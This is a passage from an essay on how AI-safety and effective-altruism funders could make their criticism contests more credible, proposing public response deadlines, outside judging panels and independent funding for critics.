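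The sponsor could fix that with little effort by promising to publish a response to each winning criticism by a set date, saying what it would change or why it disagreed. Anyone who later cited the contest as proof of openness would have to account for those answers. The contests came close to this only once, when the judges gave Nuño Sempere's private critique of an unnamed organisation a 12-month deadline.

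Deadlines would also help settle the dispute between Thorstad and the defenders of Open Philanthropy's contest. An outside panel could choose which criticisms deserve an answer, and the funder could still make the decision but have to explain it publicly. None of the exercises on AI risk did both.

Independent funding is the hardest remedy to arrange. Transformer reports that American government agencies have little appetite for funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who already worry about AI, many of whom have strong ties to effective altruism. Criticism of the field often depends on the same money. Transformer's article on insularity discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. *How effective altruists ignored risk* disclosed that Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded a grant to Future Perfect, a section of the news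 site Vox, for a reporting project. Both articles were sharply critical, so the money evidently didn't prevent criticism. A funder could make critics more independent by giving several years' money in advance to a university or foundation with no stake in AI safety, and letting that institution choose the critics. The funder would then have no say over who was paid and no easy way to stop the payments.
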